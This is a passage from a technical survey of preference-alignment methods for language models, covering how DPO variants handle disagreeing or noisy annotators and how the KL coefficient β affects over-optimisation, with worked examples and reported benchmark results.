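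Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, run this procedure before DPO. They use the most probable true label to choose the winner of each pair and drop pairs for which that label is a tie. They then multiply each pair's loss by a weight that rises with the agreement among its annotators, counting reliable annotators more. If all annotators are equally reliable, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for a 3–1 vote and 0.50 for an even split. The policy therefore moves more slowly on disputed pairs, but the loss still has a single winner for each pair and keeps pushing the policy towards it with no stopping point.

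The trained models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares their answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this win rate rose from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3% when the training data was MultiPref, and from 28.8% to 31.8% when it was HelpSteer2.

The HelpSteer2 result is odd because that dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used the position of each rating in the list as a stand-in for a person. They found that the six positions had somewhat different patterns of scores, so the positions may carry some information about who gave the ratings. But the method also discarded 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% of each under a plain average, so some of the gain may come from dropping doubtful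 pairs. When the researchers instead dropped the MultiPref pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, the win rate was 36.1%, lower than with the full method.

The average reliability score on MultiPref was 0.65. Random labelling would give 0.33 because there are three possible labels. Most of the scores below 0.4 belonged to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. A low score can therefore mean there is too little data to judge an annotator, and developers should not treat it as evidence of carelessness.

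### RE-PO: checking each label against the policy

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item, since a single label has nothing to agree or disagree with. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013 for ranking items, eases this requirement by giving every item a Bradley–Terry score. A comparison of a with b then also helps to predict how a will do against c. If p is the probability of a choice according to the scores, an annotator with reliability η makes that choice with probability

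pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)

Robust enhanced policy optimization (RE-PO) applies this formula to language models, with the policy's own predicted preference, σ(m), as p. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute p, the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice.
2. Compute the probability that the label is correct, w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ).
3. Update the policy on the loss −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m), which mixes the recorded label with its reverse.
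4. Move the annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

Suppose an annotator has four labels in the batch and a reliability of 0.9, the starting value in the main experiments. The last two columns give the push towards the recorded choice, which is 1 − p for DPO and w − p for RE-PO.

| Policy's probability for the recorded choice (p) | Probability that the label is correct (w) | Push under DPO | Push under RE-PO |
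|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The average w is 0.755, so the annotator's estimated reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.885. DPO makes its largest update on the fourth label, which conflicts most with the policy. RE-PO makes a smaller update on that label than on the second or third.

*RE-PO* states that a w close to zero reverses the direction of training, towards the true preference. The formula does not do this for an annotator with a reliability above one half, because w is then always larger than p. A suspicious label from that annotator has less influence, but the update still favours the recorded choice. If an annotator's reliability is below one half, all of their labels count as evidence for the opposite choice. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead gives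 every comparison its own reliability, so it can reverse one label without treating the annotator's other labels as unreliable.

### Results on MultiPref and the convergence theorem

MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, so *RE-PO* could estimate a reliability for each. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with *RE-PO* for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. With a second model, from DeepSeek, as the judge, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but a tail of annotators had much lower ones.

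These gains probably did not come from knowing who gave each label. The paper's main experiments used preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts, without annotator identifiers, and gave all the labels one shared reliability. The gains over DPO were just as large: 7.0 points for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for Llama-3-8B. The paper does not include a run on MultiPref with one shared reliability, which would show what the identifiers add. The gains also depend on the starting reliability. For Mistral-7B, the win rate was 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9 and about 31% with 0.75 or 0.99, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO. In the later comparison by Cho, Ahn and Yun, RE-PO did about as well as ordinary DPO.

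The paper also proves that repeated updates converge to an annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, provided that the policy's predicted preferences already equal the true ones, the averages are over unlimited data, and the predictions are not all 50%. The first condition assumes what training is supposed to achieve. Without it, the labels alone cannot determine which solution is correct, because the formula gives the same result if p is replaced by 1 − p and η by 1 − η. A policy with every preference backwards and annotators who are right 20% of the time would fit the data as well as a correct policy and annotators who are right 80% of the time. Starting with a high reliability value and a reasonably good model makes the backwards solution unlikely, but the paper acknowledges that the method could go wrong if the starting model is badly misaligned.

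### When a minority taste looks like a mistake

RE-PO assumes that each comparison has an error-free underlying preference, which a label either matches or does not. An annotator with different preferences therefore looks unreliable. Suppose most annotators prefer longer responses, and the policy has learned to give the longer response in each pair a probability of 90%. One annotator always prefers the shorter response. With a starting reliability of 0.9, each of their labels has w = 0.5. If each update fully replaced the old reliability with the new average, this annotator's reliability would fall to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.01. From the second update onwards, their labels favouring short responses would push the policy towards long ones.

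Few people disagree with the majority about everything. Suppose the policy predicts each preference with 90% confidence, and an annotator agrees with it on 60% of pairs and disagrees on the rest because their tastes differ on some subjects. Their estimated reliability settles at 0.625, the same as for an annotator who shares the majority's tastes but reverses 37.5% of their labels by accident. The method then discounts all the first annotator's labels, including those on questions of fact, where they may be as accurate as anyone.

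*RE-PO* does not test whether its method can tell careless annotators from those with unusual tastes. Its controlled experiment copied UltraFeedback for imaginary annotators, reversed a known share of the labels at random, and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, but none of these annotators had different tastes. MultiPref does contain real disagreement, but the only outcome measured there was a model judge's win rate, which cannot show whether the distrusted annotators were careless or unusual. The two labels that the paper examines in detail do look like mistakes. In one, the chosen response answered a question that called for a single number and then added invented problems. RE-PO gave this label a 4% chance of being correct.

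Huang and colleagues respond to this objection by describing the true preference as a statistical device for combining labels, not a claim that one answer is right. But this description doesn't change their calculation, so an annotator who disagrees with the others still loses influence.

### EM-DPO: inferring types of annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use expectation–maximisation to find out what kind of person each annotator is, where RE-PO uses it to find out how accurate they are. Their method, EM-DPO, assumes that there are K types with different rewards, and keeps a separate policy for each. It needs to know which labels came from the same person, but nothing else about that person. Two steps alternate:

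1. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a type's policy gives to all of that person's choices, and multiply the result by the type's estimated share of the population. Dividing by the sum over types gives the probability that the person belongs to each type.
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Then train each type's policy with DPO on everyone's labels, weighted by the probability that the annotator is of that type.

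Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and an annotator has made three choices. The first type's policy gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second type's policy gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so there is an 85% probability that the annotator belongs to the first type. The annotator's labels then get a weight of 0.85 in training the first policy and 0.15 in training the second. Someone who consistently prefers short answers thus contributes to a policy for people like them, whereas RE-PO would discount their labels.

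A developer who knows a user's type can serve the policy trained for that type. For when the type is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single shared policy that minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. Suppose type 1 gets 6 from its own policy and 4 from the shared one, while type 2 gets 1 from its own and 0.5 from the shared one. Type 2 has the lower reward, but type 1 has the larger regret, 2 against 0.5, so training shifts towards type 1. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards does not change its regret, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. This avoids one of the objections to max-min described earlier. In practice, the method trains a policy on the weighted labels for a few batches, measures each type's regret, raises the weight of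 the types with larger regrets and repeats.

### Two-way and three-way choices

Step 1 of EM-DPO works only if different mixtures of types produce different labels. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one two-way choice per person can fail to provide this, however many people take part. Suppose half the population gives responses a, b and c rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. The halves cancel out in every two-way comparison:

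| | Sharply divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 50% | 50% |
| b over c | 50% | 50% |
| a over c | 50% | 50% |
| Best of three | a 44%, b 12%, c 44% | 33% each |

The difference shows when people choose the best of three, because hardly anyone in the divided population puts b first. Each half has a favourite that it likes much better.

The general result relies on a theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012). If each person makes one choice from at least three options, the choices of an unlimited population determine the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires rewards to be weighted sums of known features of the responses, such as relevance and style, with only the weights differing between people. The features must vary enough, people's weights must be independent of the options they see, and extreme weights must be rare enough. Under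 these conditions, three-way choices can reveal the average reward, which the earlier proof showed that anonymous two-way labels cannot do. However, nobody has a complete list of the relevant features for a language model's responses.

The paper states the negative result for any finite number of two-way choices per person, but proves it only for one. As with the linked labels described earlier, two choices by the same person are enough to separate the populations in the table. Someone from the divided population who compares a with b twice makes the same choice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering one person's weights from two-way choices alone requires at least as many varied comparisons as there are features.

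They tested the claim with simulated annotators who chose phrases to suit their personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Personalities 1 and 2 were exact opposites and each made up 30% of the population, while personality 3 made up 40%. Each annotator made one choice. The table shows how accurately the trained policies, based on Mistral 7B, predicted each personality's choices. For EM-DPO, the table gives the accuracy of whichever policy suited that personality best.

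| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy with the two opposed personalities, but it remained much closer to chance than to the accuracy possible when the types were known. Each three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way choice, since picking the best of three amounts to two comparisons. A fairer test would give the two-way version twice as many people.

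The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers broken down by country. The researchers simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions, with answers drawn at the frequencies found in their country. Having this many labels per person should have made EM-DPO's task easier. Its accuracy was higher than ordinary DPO's for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but lower for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). It produced larger margins than both ordinary DPO and policies trained on the true country labels. The researchers take this as a sign that it found structure within countries, but a larger margin without higher accuracy may only mean a more confident policy, which the method's five rounds of training could produce by themselves.

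The shared policy reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. These figures measure regret for the types that EM-DPO inferred, calculated from the rewards implied by EM-DPO's policies. On the personality data, EM-DPO inferred four types although there were only three personalities, so the type with the largest regret may not correspond to any real group.

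### Group robust preference optimization

A developer who already knows each annotator's group does not need to infer types. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the group's name to the prompt and train the policy to minimise the average DPO loss of whichever group has the highest. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all labels, so a group with few labels has little influence.

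The method gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies each weight by e^(step size × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add to 1. The next policy update counts each group's labels in proportion to its weight, with a correction for group size. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 44% and 56% after one step. After ten steps with unchanged losses, the second group would have 92% of the weight. Normally its loss falls as its labels count for more, and the weights stabilise.

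Because the prompt names the group, the policy can give each group a different answer. An unrestricted policy could therefore satisfy every group at once, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that the robust objective then has the same optimum as the ordinary one. The weights matter only because the network and its training are limited, so fitting one group better can mean fitting another worse. Someone also has to tell the model which group a user belongs to, because the weights don't determine which group's answer to give when the group is unknown.

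A group can also have a high loss even when the policy serves it well. If a group's members split 60–40 on every pair, no policy can bring the group's loss below 0.67, while the minimum for a group that splits 90–10 is 0.33. Even after the policy has fitted both groups perfectly, the method keeps adding weight to the 60–40 group. EM-DPO avoids this problem by using regret, which measures how far a group is from the best result it could get. Ramesh and colleagues recognise that protecting the worst group can lower average performance, so they offer a setting that mixes the worst group's loss with the average loss.

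The paper's main language-model experiment used the IPO loss instead of DPO's. It trained Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA for Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The chosen response was the most common answer in the country, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other answers. Over five seeds, the group robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the country with the worst results, and it narrowed the gap between countries. The paper shows these improvements in charts without stating their size. The experiment concerns fairness between countries, not within them, because people who gave less common answers have no influence on which response is preferred.

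In simulations with 300 preferences and two groups, the robust method's advantage depended on how the groups differed. When they differed only in size, simply giving the smaller group's labels more weight did nearly as well. The robust method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were harder to learn, although in some of these tests its IPO version overfitted and chose worse responses than ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues expect no significant benefit when the groups are equal in size and difficulty.

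### Group distributional preference optimization

Members of one group can also disagree among themselves, and a model might be meant to reflect that. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose group distributional preference optimization for this purpose. The model first produces a short statement of opinion, which they call a belief, and then writes a response that expresses it. The loss has two parts:

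- The calibration part trains the model's probabilities for the possible beliefs to match their shares in the group. It combines a KL divergence with the usual loss for predicting example text.
- The preference part is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. Given the belief "very bad job", for instance, a response that expresses this view is the chosen one, and a response that expresses another view is the rejected one.

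The added belief removes the conflict between labels. Without it, the same two responses appear in both orders, and DPO exaggerates the majority preference. For a survey question about the European Union's response to climate change, the target distribution has 56% answering "somewhat good job" and 8% "very bad job". If rejected answers are drawn at random, pairs of these two answers favour the first by 7 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds formula then multiplies the reference policy's odds by 7^10, or about 280 million. The reference policy has already learned roughly the right shares from example answers, so this multiplication can only distort them.

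The experiments confirm the distortion. Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn GlobalOpinionQA into short dialogues and trained models separately for three countries. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia-2.8B's distribution of beliefs and the survey's, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Country | Example answers only | DPO | Group distributional preference optimization |
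|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO more than doubled the distance in all three countries, and the new method reduced it by between a third and almost a half. The improvement came from the calibration part, since training on the preference part alone did not bring the distribution closer to the survey. The method also had the lowest distance on Amazon film reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5 and the response was an accompanying review.

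These distances apply to the beliefs that the model announces, not to the responses that follow. GPT-4o judged that the response contained the announced opinion in only 57% to 59% of cases, though DPO did worse, at 39% to 47%. The spread of views in the responses could therefore be further from the survey than the table suggests.

Yao and colleagues also report that DPO's margins for minority responses were negative and kept falling, whereas their method raised both majority and minority margins. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because DPO's minority margins can be negative even when the policy fits the labels exactly. If 7 out of 8 labels favour one response, such a policy has a margin of −1.95 on the rows where the label favours the other response. In their method, the margin compares two responses for a stated belief, so majority and minority rows no longer push the same margin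 in opposite directions, and both margins can be positive.

### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in what the developer has to record when collecting labels. Adding most of this information later would be difficult.

| Method | What must come with each label | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene before DPO | An identifier for the annotator | Several labels per pair and many per annotator |
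| RE-PO | An identifier for the annotator, or none if all share one reliability | A starting model that already predicts most choices |
| EM-DPO | An identifier that links each person's labels | Several choices per person, or one choice from three or more responses; a number of types |
| Group robust preference optimization | The annotator's group | The user's group when the model answers |
| Group distributional preference optimization | The belief that each response expresses | The share of each belief in the group; a separate model for each group |

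Annotator identifiers can be random numbers, so they need not reveal who anyone is. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator on average, which should be enough to estimate a single reliability score for most annotators. Estimating each annotator's tastes on many subjects takes more labels. Group labels are simpler to use, but they can miss much of the disagreement, as the five-country survey showed.

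Three-way choices may require less change than they seem to, because participants in PRISM and Community Alignment already saw up to four responses at once. A developer who splits such a choice into pairs without recording that they belong together loses the information that EM-DPO could use.

A developer can't tell from an annotator's identifier alone whether that person is unreliable or has different tastes. One way to check is to hold out some labels from each annotator with a low reliability score, and test whether a policy trained on similar annotators predicts them better than the general policy does. Neither policy could predict random mistakes. Better predictions could reflect a taste for short answers, but they could also reflect a careless habit of choosing the shorter text, so the developer would still have to ask some of these annotators for their reasons.

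## Experiments that vary the penalty coefficient

Most of the experiments described so far change the labels or the loss at a fixed β, while others change β and keep the labels fixed. According to the odds formula, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the multiplier for a 3–1 vote from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion. But training usually stops well short of the optimum, so researchers have to measure what β does in practice.

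### How to read a sweep

In a β sweep, researchers train several policies from the same reference policy and on the same data, each with a different β. They measure each policy's quality, as a reward or a win rate, and its KL divergence from the reference policy. They then plot each policy as a point, with divergence on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical. A lower β normally moves the point to the right, and the points show how much quality the method achieves at each distance from the reference policy.

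The scale of β depends on the loss, as the calculations for DPO and IPO showed, so comparing two methods at the same divergence, or by their best points, is fairer than comparing them at the same β.

Quality can also fall as divergence grows, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model. DPO has no separate reward model, and *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO and whether a slight drop in performance in one of the paper's experiments was an example.

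### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven values of β for each of three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss gives no incentive to increase the margin beyond a fixed size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

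Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. With the weakest penalties, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the data and declined over the rest of the epoch as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and started to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. With 256 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, but the same pattern appeared across many runs and with a Gemma model trained on Anthropic's data.

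The researchers fitted the win rates with a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

win rate = d × (A − B log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

A and B are constants fitted to the data. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this formula.

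Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards on preference pairs predicted the win rate well. To choose β, a developer therefore has to generate responses and have someone judge them, rather than look for the lowest loss on held-out labels.

A less obvious drawback of a high β is that the policy may rely more on response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implied reward, and found that it was a better predictor in small models and in models trained with a high β. They suggest that a policy constrained by its size or by the penalty relies more on simple features of the data. If so, a developer who raises β out of caution may get a policy that has learned mainly about length.

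### Why both responses can lose probability

As the earlier example of a 3–1 vote showed, the DPO loss fixes the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not their total. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a pair in which each response is preferred once. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the loss is equally low whether the trained policy gives them 50% each or puts nearly all its probability on a third response that no annotator has compared with any other. The margin is zero in both cases, so the two policies have the same loss whatever the value of β.

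In practice, the starting point and the network's shared parameters determine which of these solutions training finds. To observe this directly, the researchers trained a small network to choose sequences of actions, using a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The trends were similar with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results.

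The chosen responses can become less likely even when training is going well. Developers often train the reference policy on these responses first, so they resemble its output. Averaged over the reference policy's output, log(π/π₀) equals minus the KL divergence of the reference policy from the trained one, which is negative whenever the two policies differ. For example, if a policy moves from an even split between two responses to 80–20, one response gains probability and the other loses it, but the average is −0.22. In the summarisation experiment, win rates improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only after their probability fell further.

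### Is the KL penalty too weak?

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that over-optimisation comes partly from the choice of penalty. The labels cover responses that the reference policy tends to write, so the estimated rewards are fairly accurate for these but can be badly wrong for rare responses. A good penalty should therefore be large when the policy raises the probability of a rare response by a large factor. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of that factor, which is 6.9 for a thousandfold increase, while the chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself.

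An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. Nobody has labelled responses B and C, so the data cannot show which is good, and the estimated rewards happen to rank them in the wrong order. The last two columns give the optimal policies for these estimates at β = 0.1. χPO is the method that Huang and colleagues propose.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | χPO |
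|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 2% |

The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference policy, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. DPO also lowers the probability of both labelled responses, A and D. In this small case, strengthening the KL penalty by raising β to 0.5 would bring DPO's average up to 0.33, close to χPO's. Huang and colleagues prove that in harder cases no value of β gives DPO a good compromise between relying on the estimates too much and learning too little from them.

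χPO changes one part of the DPO loss. In the margin, it replaces log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can then multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, whereas the KL penalty alone allows up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and 22,000.

The extra term in χPO does little for the minority in a split vote, because it limits how far a response's probability can rise but not how far it can fall. If a prompt has only two responses, with even reference odds, a 3–1 vote at β = 0.1 makes χPO multiply the odds of the more popular response by about 8,000, compared with 59,049 for DPO. The less popular response still ends up with a probability of about 0.01% under χPO.

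The theory behind χPO also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Its main guarantee is that χPO will do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the corresponding guarantee for preferences in general, including those that no single reward function can fit. Pooling labels from annotators who want different things often produces such preferences.

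The researchers varied both β and the length of training. They trained Pythia 1B to write summaries, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates (%) over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

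At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, χPO and DPO perform about equally. χPO does better with longer training or a lower β. Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because χPO stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β and the comparison did not include DPO with β above 0.05. Training for four epochs instead of one lowered DPO's score by 18 points, and dividing β by ten lowered it by 41.

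### Poor reference text and flipped labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested β with two kinds of noise in the data. They call poor text pointwise noise, and in their experiments it affected only the reference policy, which was trained on it before DPO began. Pairwise noise means pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, like the flips in the experiments on label noise.

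To create a poor reference policy, they first trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews written by the model before any fine-tuning. They kept the same preference pairs for DPO. When all the preliminary training text was poor, policies with β = 0.01 did better than those with β = 0.1. They repeated the test with Anthropic's dialogue data, replacing chosen responses with rejected ones in the preliminary training. The more rejected responses they used, the lower the best β was.

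This makes intuitive sense, because β penalises departure from the reference policy, and there is less reason to stay close to a bad one. The paper expresses the relationship as

best β = √( V / (2η) )

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy and η is the KL divergence that the policy needs. If the policy has to go four times as far, the best β is half as large. The formula holds only for small departures. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the formula implies a divergence of 12.5, but with two responses the divergence cannot exceed 0.69.

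When 40% of the labels were flipped, lowering β did not bring performance back to the level reached with clean labels. In the ideal case, it would have nearly done so. If 90% of careful labels favour a response and 40% of all labels are flipped, 58% of the recorded labels favour it, and reducing β from 0.1 to about 0.015 would restore the original multiplier. This assumes enough labels to estimate the 58% share accurately. When each pair has one label, the policy may instead fit individual labels, and a lower β lets it move further towards both the wrong and the right ones.

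#### The loss and its second coefficient

To deal with flips, Wu and colleagues propose distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), which adds a second coefficient, β′:

loss = −β′ log( average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

As β′ grows, this loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. With the default of β′ = 1, it is the logarithm of the average probability, whereas DPO uses the average of the logarithms. Each pair's gradient gets an extra weight of σ(m)^(1/β′) divided by the average of that quantity, so pairs that conflict with the policy contribute less.

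Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the policy gives the recorded choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. Under DPO, the two labels affect the update with strengths of 0.10 and 0.95, so the surprising label has much more influence. With β′ = 1, the extra weights are 1.89 and 0.11, which change the strengths to 0.19 and 0.10.

If the average runs over the whole dataset and β′ = 1, this discounting leaves a split vote with no finite optimal margin, just as under majority vote. The four labels of a 3–1 vote contribute 0.75σ(m) + 0.25σ(−m) to the average, and this sum keeps growing with the margin m. With β′ = 2 the optimal margin is finite, at 2.20, but twice that of ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO in effect treats the dissenting label as a mistake, which is reasonable for flipped labels but not for differences in taste.

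#### Results

The main experiments used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue data. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the response recorded as preferred has the higher implied reward. GPT-4 determined the win rate by comparing the model's responses with the chosen ones in the dataset.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
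|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best on every measure. With 40% flips, it also stayed slightly closer to the reference policy than DPO did (a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32), so its better results did not come from moving further from that policy. With Llama-2-13B, its win rate was 63.7%, compared with 59.1% for DPO.

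The win rates are hard to trust, however. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, while its accuracy fell by 7. Wrong labels should not improve a policy, so differences of a few points may reflect chance or the judge. When the researchers flipped no labels, raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.15 increased its win rate by one point, nearly half of Dr. DPO's lead. In the later comparison by Cho, Ahn and Yun, Dr. DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO.

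The paper also replaced the KL divergence with other measures of departure. With one of them, the win rate was 41% at β = 0.1 and 58% at β = 0.000001. A value of β that works well with one loss can therefore work poorly with another.

### Setting β by batch

A single β may also suit some pairs better than others. In *β-DPO*, Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Anthropic's data. The two responses in each original pair are fairly similar, while in the other version a small model wrote the rejected responses, which made them much easier to tell from the preferred ones. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Pythia 1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33% with the original pairs, but raising β helped with the easier pairs.

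Their method therefore raises β for batches with large margins:

β for the batch = β₀ × ( 1 + α × (average margin in the batch − running average) )

Here β₀ is the starting value, usually 0.1, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If α = 0.5 and a batch's average margin is 0.4 above the running average, β rises from 0.1 to 0.12 for that batch.

The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose margins are close to the running average. This tends to remove very easy pairs and pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the policy. Some of the conflicting labels are mistakes, but once the policy has learned the majority's preference, dissenting labels from a split vote also conflict strongly with it.

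On Anthropic's data, the win rate rose from 26.2% to 30.2% for Pythia 410M, from 42.8% to 48.7% for the 1.4B model and from 51.5% to 57.1% for the 2.8B model. For the 2.8B model, changing β without filtering gave 55.2%, and filtering with a fixed β gave 53.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B model rose from 40.4% to 43.4%.

Applying the same rule to each pair separately worked badly. When 40% of the pairs were of the easier kind, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with β set for each batch and 16.8% with β set for each pair. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which receive extreme values of β without averaging.

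### Setting β by pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a different rule that does work for individual pairs. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would treat a pair if β were slightly different:

1. Take the scores that the policy and the reference policy give to each possible next token. Exaggerating the difference between them by a small fraction ε approximates a policy trained with a lower β, and shrinking it by the same fraction approximates one trained with a higher β.
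2. Under each of the three policies, compute the log of the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected response's.
3. If this log-ratio is highest with the lower β and lowest with the higher one, use β/(1 + ε) for the pair. If the order is reversed, use β/(1 − ε). Otherwise, leave β unchanged.
4. After the update, make the average of the batch's values the new starting β.

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two alternatives are 0.099 and 0.101. Each change is small, but they accumulate because the starting value moves too. The extra computation is minor because DPO already runs both models on the two responses.

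If the adjustment in step 1 applied to whole responses instead of tokens, the rule would depend only on the sign of the margin. Pairs with a positive margin would get a lower β, and pairs with a negative margin a higher one. In a 3–1 vote where the policy already favours the majority's response, the dissenting label would get a higher β and therefore slightly more influence on the policy.

*β-DPO* does the opposite, raising β when margins are large. Lee and colleagues confirmed on Anthropic's data that the pairs their rule assigned a higher β had smaller margins on average. They suspect that the per-pair version of *β-DPO* failed because it gave too little weight to confusing pairs.

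Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with ε-DPO, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for *β-DPO*. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate rose from 26.8% with DPO to 35.6% with ε-DPO, but the gain was only 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge. The comparison figures came from other papers. *β-DPO* reported a DPO baseline of 21.0% for Mistral, although both studies followed the same published set-up, so training details may explain part of any difference between papers.

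Lee and colleagues also swept β over 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The best win rate was higher with ε-DPO than with DPO. The sweep included TR-DPO, which periodically moves the reference policy towards the trained one. TR-DPO drifted further from the original model and did not match ε-DPO at the same divergence.

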